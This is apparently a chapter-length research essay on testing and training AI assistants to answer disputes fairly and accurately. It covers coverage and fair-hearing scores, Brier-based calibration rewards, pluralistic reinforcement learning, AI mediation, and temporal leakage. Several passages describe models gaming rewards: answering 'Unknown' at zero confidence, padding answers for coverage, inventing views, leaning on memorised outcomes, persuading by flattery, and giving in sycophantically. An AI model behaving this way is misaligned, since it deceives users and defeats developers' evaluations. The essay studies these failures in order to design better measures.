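Hewitt and colleagues measured how conversations with AI models affect people's opinions. They took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. The proposals covered taxes, benefits, energy, voting and chatbots, including a proposal that chatbots should cite only peer-reviewed science or major news outlets.

The team recruited 4,088 Americans and assigned each one of 12 topics and one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Participants gave their opinions on the proposals before and after a conversation. Three-quarters discussed their topic, for about ten minutes on average, and the rest talked about travel.

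Proposals that had gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support after conversations about the topic. There was no sign of this among people who had talked about travel, so discussing the topic seems to have caused the change. About 44 percent of those who discussed the topic said the conversation had changed their views. The six models had similar effects, although participants found some more accurate and enjoyable than others.

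The conversations did not reduce polarisation. In the original polls, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points on a 0-to-10 scale, but the conversations left it almost unchanged. Opinions as a whole became slightly more spread out, though not clearly more than among people who had talked about travel. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models may agree with users more readily than a stranger with opposing views would, but they did not test this explanation.

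If a model shifts people's opinions in the same direction as a deliberative poll did, that is modest evidence that its influence is benign. A model and a briefing booklet could produce similar changes simply by giving people the same few facts. A model might also be right to shift opinions the other way, if it used information that the poll's briefing left out. Hewitt and colleagues therefore advise developers to investigate large differences case by case, and not to train models to match the polls.

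Their method is harder to apply to the graded exercise dispute, because nobody has held a deliberative poll on it. Someone could convene one with patients, clinicians and members of the public, but its results would go out of date. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed within a few years.

### Objections to the standard

A fair procedure does not make a factual claim true. Parents, teachers and facilitators could have discussed facilitated communication courteously for a month and would still have been wrong about who was typing.

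Defenders of deliberation can reply that it often improves factual beliefs, because participants hear from competing experts and learn from people unlike themselves. If the scientists in Cumbria had given the sheep farmers an equal hearing, they would not have wasted an experiment on fenced plots. This shows that including people helps when they know something relevant, but it gives no reason to treat a fair answer as a correct one.

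A second difficulty is that the patients whose posts an assistant summarises can't correct its answer, because they aren't part of the conversation. The user can object on their behalf, but she may not know what they would say, and models sometimes give in to objections that are wrong.

Part of the standard still applies, because the Discourse Quality Index scores one speech at a time and an answer, like a speech, makes recommendations, gives reasons and responds to objections. Developers could also restore some of the missing correction by showing typical answers to common questions to people on each side, asking them what is wrong with the answers, and using their replies to revise the model's instructions. This would not help with rare questions, because nobody would have checked the answers in advance.

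The hardest problem is deciding whose views count. Wu and Bodhwani point out that a coverage score depends on who proposed the views, who judged them defensible and how those judges settled their disagreements. A representative sample does not solve this problem for a rare illness. About 60 people answered each question in OvertonBench. If one person in a hundred has ME/CFS, the chance that a random sample of 60 includes no patients is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55 percent. An answer that left out patients' views could then receive the maximum coverage score.

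One remedy is to recruit people because the question affects them, but that gives power to whoever decides who is affected. Patient organisations, for example, may not speak for patients who recovered and left. Critics cited in *Deliberative democracy* also say that marginalised people tend to go unheard when they deliberate alongside powerful ones. For a written answer, testers can avoid this by asking patients and doctors for their judgments separately.

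Testers have to choose whose views count, but they can publish that choice and show how much it affects the score. Suppose an answer covers four of the five views held by specialists and patients who attend clinics, but neither of the two views held only by housebound patients. Its coverage is 0.8 if testers count only the first five views, and 4/7, or 0.57, if they count all seven. Reporting both figures shows whose views the answer leaves out.

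### Scoring accuracy and fair hearing separately

None of the four measures checks whether an answer is true, so a useful test would need a separate score for accuracy.

The testers would start with questions that researchers turned out to be right about, such as whether facilitated communication works, and questions that practitioners turned out to be right about, such as whether fenced plots were a fair test for hill sheep. They would also include questions that remain open. They would ask the assistant each question neutrally, then as a user who leans towards one side, and then as one who leans towards the other. They would also separate the factual parts of a question from the parts about values, because only the factual parts can be scored for accuracy.

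For accuracy, reviewers would split the answer into claims and check each against the evidence. A claim that is more certain than the evidence allows would count as wrong. To stop a model from scoring well by saying very little, the reviewers would also list in advance the facts that any good answer needs:

accuracy = correct claims ÷ (claims made + needed facts left out)

An answer that makes ten claims, gets nine right and omits two needed facts would score 9/12, or 0.75.

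To test for fair hearing, testers would ask people who hold each view whether the answer states their main argument as they would state it, and whether it gives a reason for its conclusion that they could examine and dispute. Testers would not ask whether they agree with the conclusion. The score would be the share of views for which most holders answered yes to both questions. In the OvertonBench rating, by contrast, a person might give a low rating to an answer that describes their view perfectly and then rejects it.

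The table shows how three short answers about facilitated communication would probably do.

| Answer | Accuracy | Fair hearing |
|---|---|---|
| "No. Only gullible people ever believed in it." | Low to middling | Low |
| "Opinion is divided. Some tests were negative, but many families have seen it work." | Low | High |
| "No. In tests with different pictures, the typed answers never named the one the typist saw. The facilitators were sincere, because people can move someone's hand without feeling that they are doing it." | High | Fairly high |

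The two scores should stay separate. If a developer averaged them, an answer with 0.9 for accuracy and 0.5 for fair hearing would get the same score as one with 0.5 for accuracy and 0.9 for fair hearing, although the second could lead a family to spend years mistaking a facilitator's words for their child's. For factual questions, a developer could set a minimum accuracy and compare fair hearing only among the answers that reach it.

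Using people as judges is slow and expensive. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro could predict participants' ratings well enough to rank models in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.88. But it overestimated the coverage of Claude 3.7 Sonnet by about 0.10, enough to move that model from near the bottom of the ranking to the top. Wu and Bodhwani advise checking automated judges against people, especially on perspectives that the judge's training may not cover well. Practitioners' views are probably among these, because much of what practitioners know never reaches the training text.

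The result is also less precise when there are few human judges. If 10 out of 20 housebound patients say that an answer states their argument properly, the true share among similar patients could plausibly be from about 28 to 72 percent. If 50 out of 100 say so, the range narrows to about 40 to 60 percent. Housebound patients may also need a short answer to judge, a simple form and several days to reply.

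## Training an assistant to do this

A developer that can score an assistant's answers can also train the assistant on those scores. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to the same question, a grader scores them, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The model gets better at whatever earns a high score, which may not be what the developer wanted. The score could depend on how well an answer follows written principles, how well the model's confidence matches the facts, how many views the answer covers, or whether people on both sides endorse it.

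### Written principles

Anthropic and OpenAI both use their written principles in training. To teach a model to handle disputes between research and experience, a developer would invent questions such as "Is this therapy safe?" and pair each with conflicting sources. The model would answer, and a grader would reward the answers that better fit the principles. Anthropic reduced sycophancy this way, with a copy of Claude as the grader.

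The method works poorly when two principles conflict. In the graded exercise, stating a well-founded judgment can conflict with being wary of promoting one's own views. If the grader favours one principle in some examples and the other in the rest, the model doesn't learn a consistent rule.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for such conflicts on a large scale in *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*. They took pairs of values from a list of 3,307 that Claude had expressed in real conversations, and generated more than 300,000 requests in which it is hard to satisfy both values. One request was about whether an internet company should charge poor rural customers less. Claude Opus 4 argued strongly for lower prices, while GPT-4.1 stressed profit.

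The team gave the requests to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and scored each answer from 0 (strongly against a value) to 6 (strongly for it). At least two models differed meaningfully on over 220,000 requests. On more than 70,000, some models favoured a value that others opposed.

The researchers also checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification. All five violated it 5 to 13 times as often on requests that divided the models as on other requests. Some of these requests exposed contradictions in the specification, such as one between assuming that users mean well and refusing to help with something risky. The three models that graded the answers often disagreed about whether an answer complied. Their agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

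The test is somewhat biased towards Claude, which supplied the values and did most of the scoring, and the developers have since replaced the models. It still suggests a simple check to run before training. A developer could have several graders score fifty answers about disputed treatments and add a worked example to the principles wherever the graders disagree.

### Rewards for calibration

A grader can judge whether an answer sounds suitably confident, but not whether it deserved to be. Where the right answer is known, a formula can do this. The Brier score is the squared gap between the model's confidence and the result:

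Brier score = (q − a)²

Here q is the model's stated probability that its answer is right, and a is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A lower score is better. If the true chance of being right is p, the average score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The model can't reduce the first term, p(1 − p), by changing its stated confidence. The second term is the penalty for stating a confidence that differs from the true chance. The table shows the average score when the true chance is 90 percent.

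| Stated confidence | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.13 |
| 90% | 0.09 |
| 100% | 0.10 |

Always answering 50 percent therefore earns a penalty almost three times as large as reporting honest confidence. Claiming certainty earns only a slightly larger penalty than honesty here, so the score does little to deter small exaggerations.

Most training on questions with known answers gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess earns as much as knowledge, and admitting ignorance earns nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtracted the Brier score from that reward:

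reward = a − (q − a)²

The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions that each required facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of the two paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. With the ordinary reward, the model answered 63.0 percent of test questions correctly, and its confidence was off by 37 percentage points on average. With the new reward, it answered 62.1 percent correctly, and its confidence was off by 3 points.

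On six other sets of questions, confidence was off by 21 points, compared with 46 after ordinary training. The improvement only partly carried over, so a model that is well calibrated on trivia may still be overconfident about a therapy. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same kind of reward and also uses the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning.

With the Brier score alone, a model can write nonsense, state 0 percent confidence and score perfectly. Adding a reward for right answers may not prevent this if the Brier score counts too heavily. Suppose a model has a 30 percent chance of being right and honestly states 30 percent confidence. Its average reward under Damani and colleagues' formula is 0.30 − 0.21 = 0.09. If the Brier score counts double, the average falls to 0.30 − 0.42 = −0.12, so the model would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with 0 percent confidence and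 get 0.

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) showed that models learn to do this. The table gives a smaller Qwen model's accuracy on similar questions after training with each of four rewards.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Right answers minus Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
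| Right answers minus twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Brier score only | About 0% | About 0% | About 0% |

With the doubled Brier score, accuracy fell, and the proportional drop was largest on the hard questions. In some runs with badly balanced rewards, the model answered "Unknown" with 0 percent confidence. The equivalent in a medical dispute would be answering "opinions differ".

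Sometimes "I don't know" is the right answer, and a reward can allow for that. Tan and colleagues describe a scheme by Kalai and colleagues that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong one. If t is 0.8, a wrong answer loses 4 points, so answering scores better on average than declining only when the model has more than an 80 percent chance of being right. A developer could set t higher for advice that might do lasting harm.

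These rewards work only when someone knows whether the answer was right. They can't be used for questions of value, such as how much risk the woman should accept, or for factual questions that nobody has studied, such as how often graded exercise does lasting harm to housebound patients.

A developer might use official guidelines as the answer key instead. For graded exercise therapy, that key would have rewarded a model for confidently recommending it in 2007 and for confidently advising against it in 2021. The model would learn to predict what NICE recommends rather than how strong the evidence is.

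*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) tests peer prediction, a method that needs no answer key because it rewards an answer for helping to predict other models' answers. It outperformed an ordinary model judge about fifty times the size of the model doing the predicting. But the researchers checked the results using questions with known answers. If all the models had learned the same false claim from the same forum posts, their answers would predict one another well, and the method could reward the mistake.

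### Rewards for covering several views

For a question about values, the answer key could be a list of reasonable views. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) trained models with such lists in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*. They started with 218,000 everyday situations, each with views that a model had written and people had reviewed. They removed the many duplicates and added new views until each situation had at least five distinct ones.

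Small models first learned to imitate 16,000 sample answers by a larger model. Each answer lists the views and then summarises them for the reader. The small models then practised on 12,000 situations for a reward with three parts:

- Coverage, worth up to 1.5 points, is the share of views on the reference list that the answer includes.
- Distinctness, worth up to 0.3 points, is the number of different views in the answer divided by the number it lists.
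- Format, worth up to 0.2 points, depends on whether the answer is laid out correctly.

Another program matches views by meaning, pairing each view in the answer with at most one on the list. Without this limit, one model scored 39.4 out of 100 instead of 54.6 on test situations with five views.

Training raised Qwen3-8B's score from 21.0 to 47.2 on new situations from the same collection. GPT-5.4, a much larger model, scored 39.2 even with explicit instructions to cover several views. But on an adapted version of OvertonBench, GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher, 0.441 to 0.428. Part of Qwen3-8B's lead on the first test may therefore have come from training on the same kind of list.

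When the researchers removed the reward for distinctness, answers kept getting longer, because the model padded them to raise its coverage. When they gave distinctness the same weight as coverage, the score on situations with five views fell from 54.6 to 43.7.

The reward also doesn't penalize views that nobody holds. An invented view doesn't reduce coverage, and it counts towards distinctness if it differs from the others. On a settled question, the reward could encourage false balance. If the list for facilitated communication included "it works for some children", an answer would earn points for including that view even if it didn't explain the experiments.

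A model wrote the original lists, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the lists may favour the values of majority groups. For a dispute about ME/CFS, patients, including those too ill to leave home, would need to help write the list.

### Rewards for endorsement by a group

A developer could reward statements that people on different sides are willing to endorse, instead of counting views. The Habermas Machine, Google DeepMind's AI mediator, does something similar. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it with 5,734 people in the UK, who discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, mostly in groups of five.

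Each person first writes a short opinion in private. One language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to choose the best ones. The participants then rank the chosen drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner. The system uses the criticisms to produce new drafts, and the group votes again.

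The drafting model learned from statements that earlier participants had rated highly, and the predicting model learned from those participants' rankings. In tests that left out some parts of the system, the simulated election contributed most to how strongly people endorsed the results.

In one experiment, a member of each group acted as mediator. These mediators were not professionals, but they received training and were promised a bonus if their statements were popular. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56 percent of the time.

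Discussion through the machine also increased agreement, which Tessler and colleagues measured as the gap between the percentages for and against a position. The gap grew by about 8 points on average. In one set of groups, the share that reached unanimity rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent. Agreement did not rise among people who only read one another's opinions.

On average, people in the minority made up 29 percent of a divided group. The machine gave their opinions a proportionate weight of 0.29 in its first statement and a greater weight of 0.36 in its revised one. However, participants' own views moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

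A developer could train an assistant this way by asking patients, clinicians and researchers to rank answers about graded exercise, then rewarding answers that all three groups rank highly. This should discourage descriptions that one side would reject as unfair. It wouldn't improve accuracy, because the Habermas Machine doesn't check facts. Even the team's 200-person virtual citizens' assembly had no expert testimony.

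In a follow-up, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) say they deliberately left the quality of information out of the original design. They suggest adding an assistant that gives participants vetted facts. They also warn that seeking endorsement from very large groups might produce short, bland statements. "Exercise helps some people and not others" would offend almost nobody but wouldn't help the woman. One remedy they propose is to find common ground in groups of ten, then among clusters of those groups, so that people can inspect the statement at each stage.

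Other critics object to the goal of consensus itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites Volpe's argument that Habermas never meant discussion to be steered towards consensus. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should support relationships between the people in a discussion, whereas participants in the Habermas Machine never talk to one another. Wu and Bodhwani warn that broad agreement may not preserve the range of people's disagreements.

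A developer could change the goal. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that prompts could make the system highlight disagreement instead. For graded exercise, the groups could then endorse a statement of what they disagree about and why, which would help the woman more than a vague compromise.

*Habermolt* (2026) goes further and has AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, because reading and writing take so much of participants' time. That could suit people with ME/CFS who are too ill for long discussions, provided their representatives described their experiences correctly.

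### A data set of past disputes

None of these rewards directly trains a model to judge a dispute between researchers and practitioners before anyone knows who is right. A developer could build a data set for this from old disputes. Each record would contain a question, a cut-off date, the studies and testimony available by then, and what people later found out. The model would see only the earlier material and give an answer with a probability, and the developer would reward it for accuracy and calibration. The table shows how some of the disputes described earlier could become records.

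| Dispute and cut-off | Question | Outcome | Were practitioners right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumbrian sheep, before the bentonite experiment | Will fenced plots give a fair test? | No | Yes |
| Cumbrian sheep, summer 1986 | Did nearly all the caesium come from one source? | No | No, and nor were officials |
| Facilitated communication, 1992 | Can typists name pictures that only they have seen? | Almost never in controlled tests | No |
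| Knee arthroscopy, 2001 | Does it relieve arthritis pain better than a sham? | Not noticeably | No |

The data set must include cases where practitioners were wrong. Suppose they were right in 80 percent of the records. A model could ignore the evidence, give them an 80 percent chance of being right every time, and get an average Brier score of 0.16, which looks good. If they were right in half the records, the best score it could get without reading the evidence would be 0.25.

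Even a balanced set of famous disputes would be unrepresentative. A better sample might start from a register of clinical trials and take every trial of a treatment that clinicians already used, whatever the result. It would include many cases in which research and experience agreed. Where only part of a dispute is settled, only that part should count towards the accuracy score. For example, the PACE trial's recovery rates under its original definition could count, but not the risk of graded exercise for housebound patients.

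### When the model already knows the outcome

If a model's training data includes the fact that the three-week ban after Chernobyl lasted for decades, the model could get the right answer from memory while appearing to reason from the evidence available in June 1986, a problem researchers call temporal leakage.

Even a faint memory can greatly improve a score. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, describe a leak as something that pulls a forecast towards the outcome:

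forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome

The weight w is 0 if nothing leaked and 1 if the answer leaked completely. Suppose the evidence in June 1986 justified a 30 percent chance that the ban would last longer than three weeks. The ban did last longer, so the honest forecast has a Brier score of 0.7² = 0.49. If w is 0.5, the forecast becomes 65 percent and the score falls to 0.35², or about 0.12. This is three-quarters of the improvement that a complete leak would give.

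The distortion is largest when the outcome surprised people and the training text covers it well, which is true of most famous disputes. A leak also does more damage in training than in testing, because training would reward the model for being confident about outcomes it has memorized, and it might then be just as confident about a new dispute.

Telling the model to forget what it learned after a certain date doesn't work reliably. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested such instructions on nine models with 470 forecasting questions and found that this failed. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) found that the instructions have some potential but also limits. According to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), they fail because models can't reliably tell which of their knowledge is too recent. It proposes splitting the model's reasoning into separate claims, checking the date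 of each, and letting the model use only those that predate the cutoff.

Leaks are also hard to detect. Researchers usually check for them by comparing a model's scores on questions settled before and after its training text ends. Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models only on questions settled after that date, so none of the answers could have leaked. Four of the five still did better on the earlier of these questions, as if there had been a leak, because models know more about events close to the end of their training text. They prove that this advantage can't be distinguished from leakage using only forecasts and outcomes.

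They suggest looking for a sudden change in accuracy at the date the training text ends, or comparing the model with one that could not have seen the outcomes. Neither check would help with the Cumbrian sheep, since every current assistant learned from text written long after 1986. Changing the names and places might not help either if the model still recognised the story.

A developer could still use settled disputes as examples for the model to imitate, with answers written only from the sources of the time. Open disputes are better for rewarding or measuring calibration. The developer could ask the model for the probability that an ongoing trial will support the clinicians who use the treatment, then score the answer when the results come out.

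This training would be slow and would require many trials. If a perfectly calibrated model gave its prediction a 70 percent chance of being right in each of 100 trials, it would usually be right in 61 to 79 of them. A hundred results could therefore barely distinguish a true rate of 70 percent from one of 80 percent.

### Who grades the answers

Open disputes and questions about values still need people or models as graders. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an attempt to involve the public. The company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the US. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of at least five prompts and explained their choices. OpenAI then had a version of GPT-5 rank the same answers according to the Model Spec.

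The people and the model agreed about 80 percent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty and on expressing uncertainty. It was lower on political and sexual content, and on criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the changes the responses suggested, postponed others and rejected the rest. It did not check with the participants that the changes reflected what they meant.

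The survey shows that a public panel can help set general rules for how an assistant behaves, but a panel would be a poor way to grade facts. The spectators who watched the train hit the nuclear flask could not tell whether the test was hard enough, and asking more of them would not have helped. OpenAI's panel was also not fully representative, because everyone on it had to be able to read English.

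Experts and practitioners have weaknesses as graders too. In 1986, a panel of government physicists might have marked down an answer that questioned the three-week forecast. A panel of facilitators would have marked down the correct answer about facilitated communication.

A developer could ask different groups to judge the parts of an answer they can judge best. People trained in research methods, including some from outside the field in dispute, would check the factual claims against the evidence. Practitioners would judge whether the answer described their experience and reasons correctly and whether someone could follow its advice. A public panel would judge questions such as how much risk an answer should treat as acceptable by default. Before relying on the first group, the developer could test its members on settled but little-known disputes, much as Cooke tests experts with seed questions.

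The minimum accuracy suggested for tests would work in training too, with points for fair hearing going only to answers that reach it.

### Why not train on deliberative polls

DeliberationBench compares how conversations with AI models and deliberative polls change people's opinions. Hewitt and colleagues advise against training a model by rewarding it for shifting users' opinions in the direction that a poll did, because the model could produce the same shift by quite different means and might sometimes influence people better than a poll would.

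Suppose a deliberative poll on graded exercise made people more favourable to it because the briefing left out how few severely ill patients had taken part in trials. A model that mentioned this might make people less favourable, and training would penalise it for telling them something true. A model that persuaded people with flattery or selective facts could get the full reward, because the measure records only how far opinions moved. Hewitt and colleagues are especially concerned about differences from a poll's results that benefit the company that made the model.
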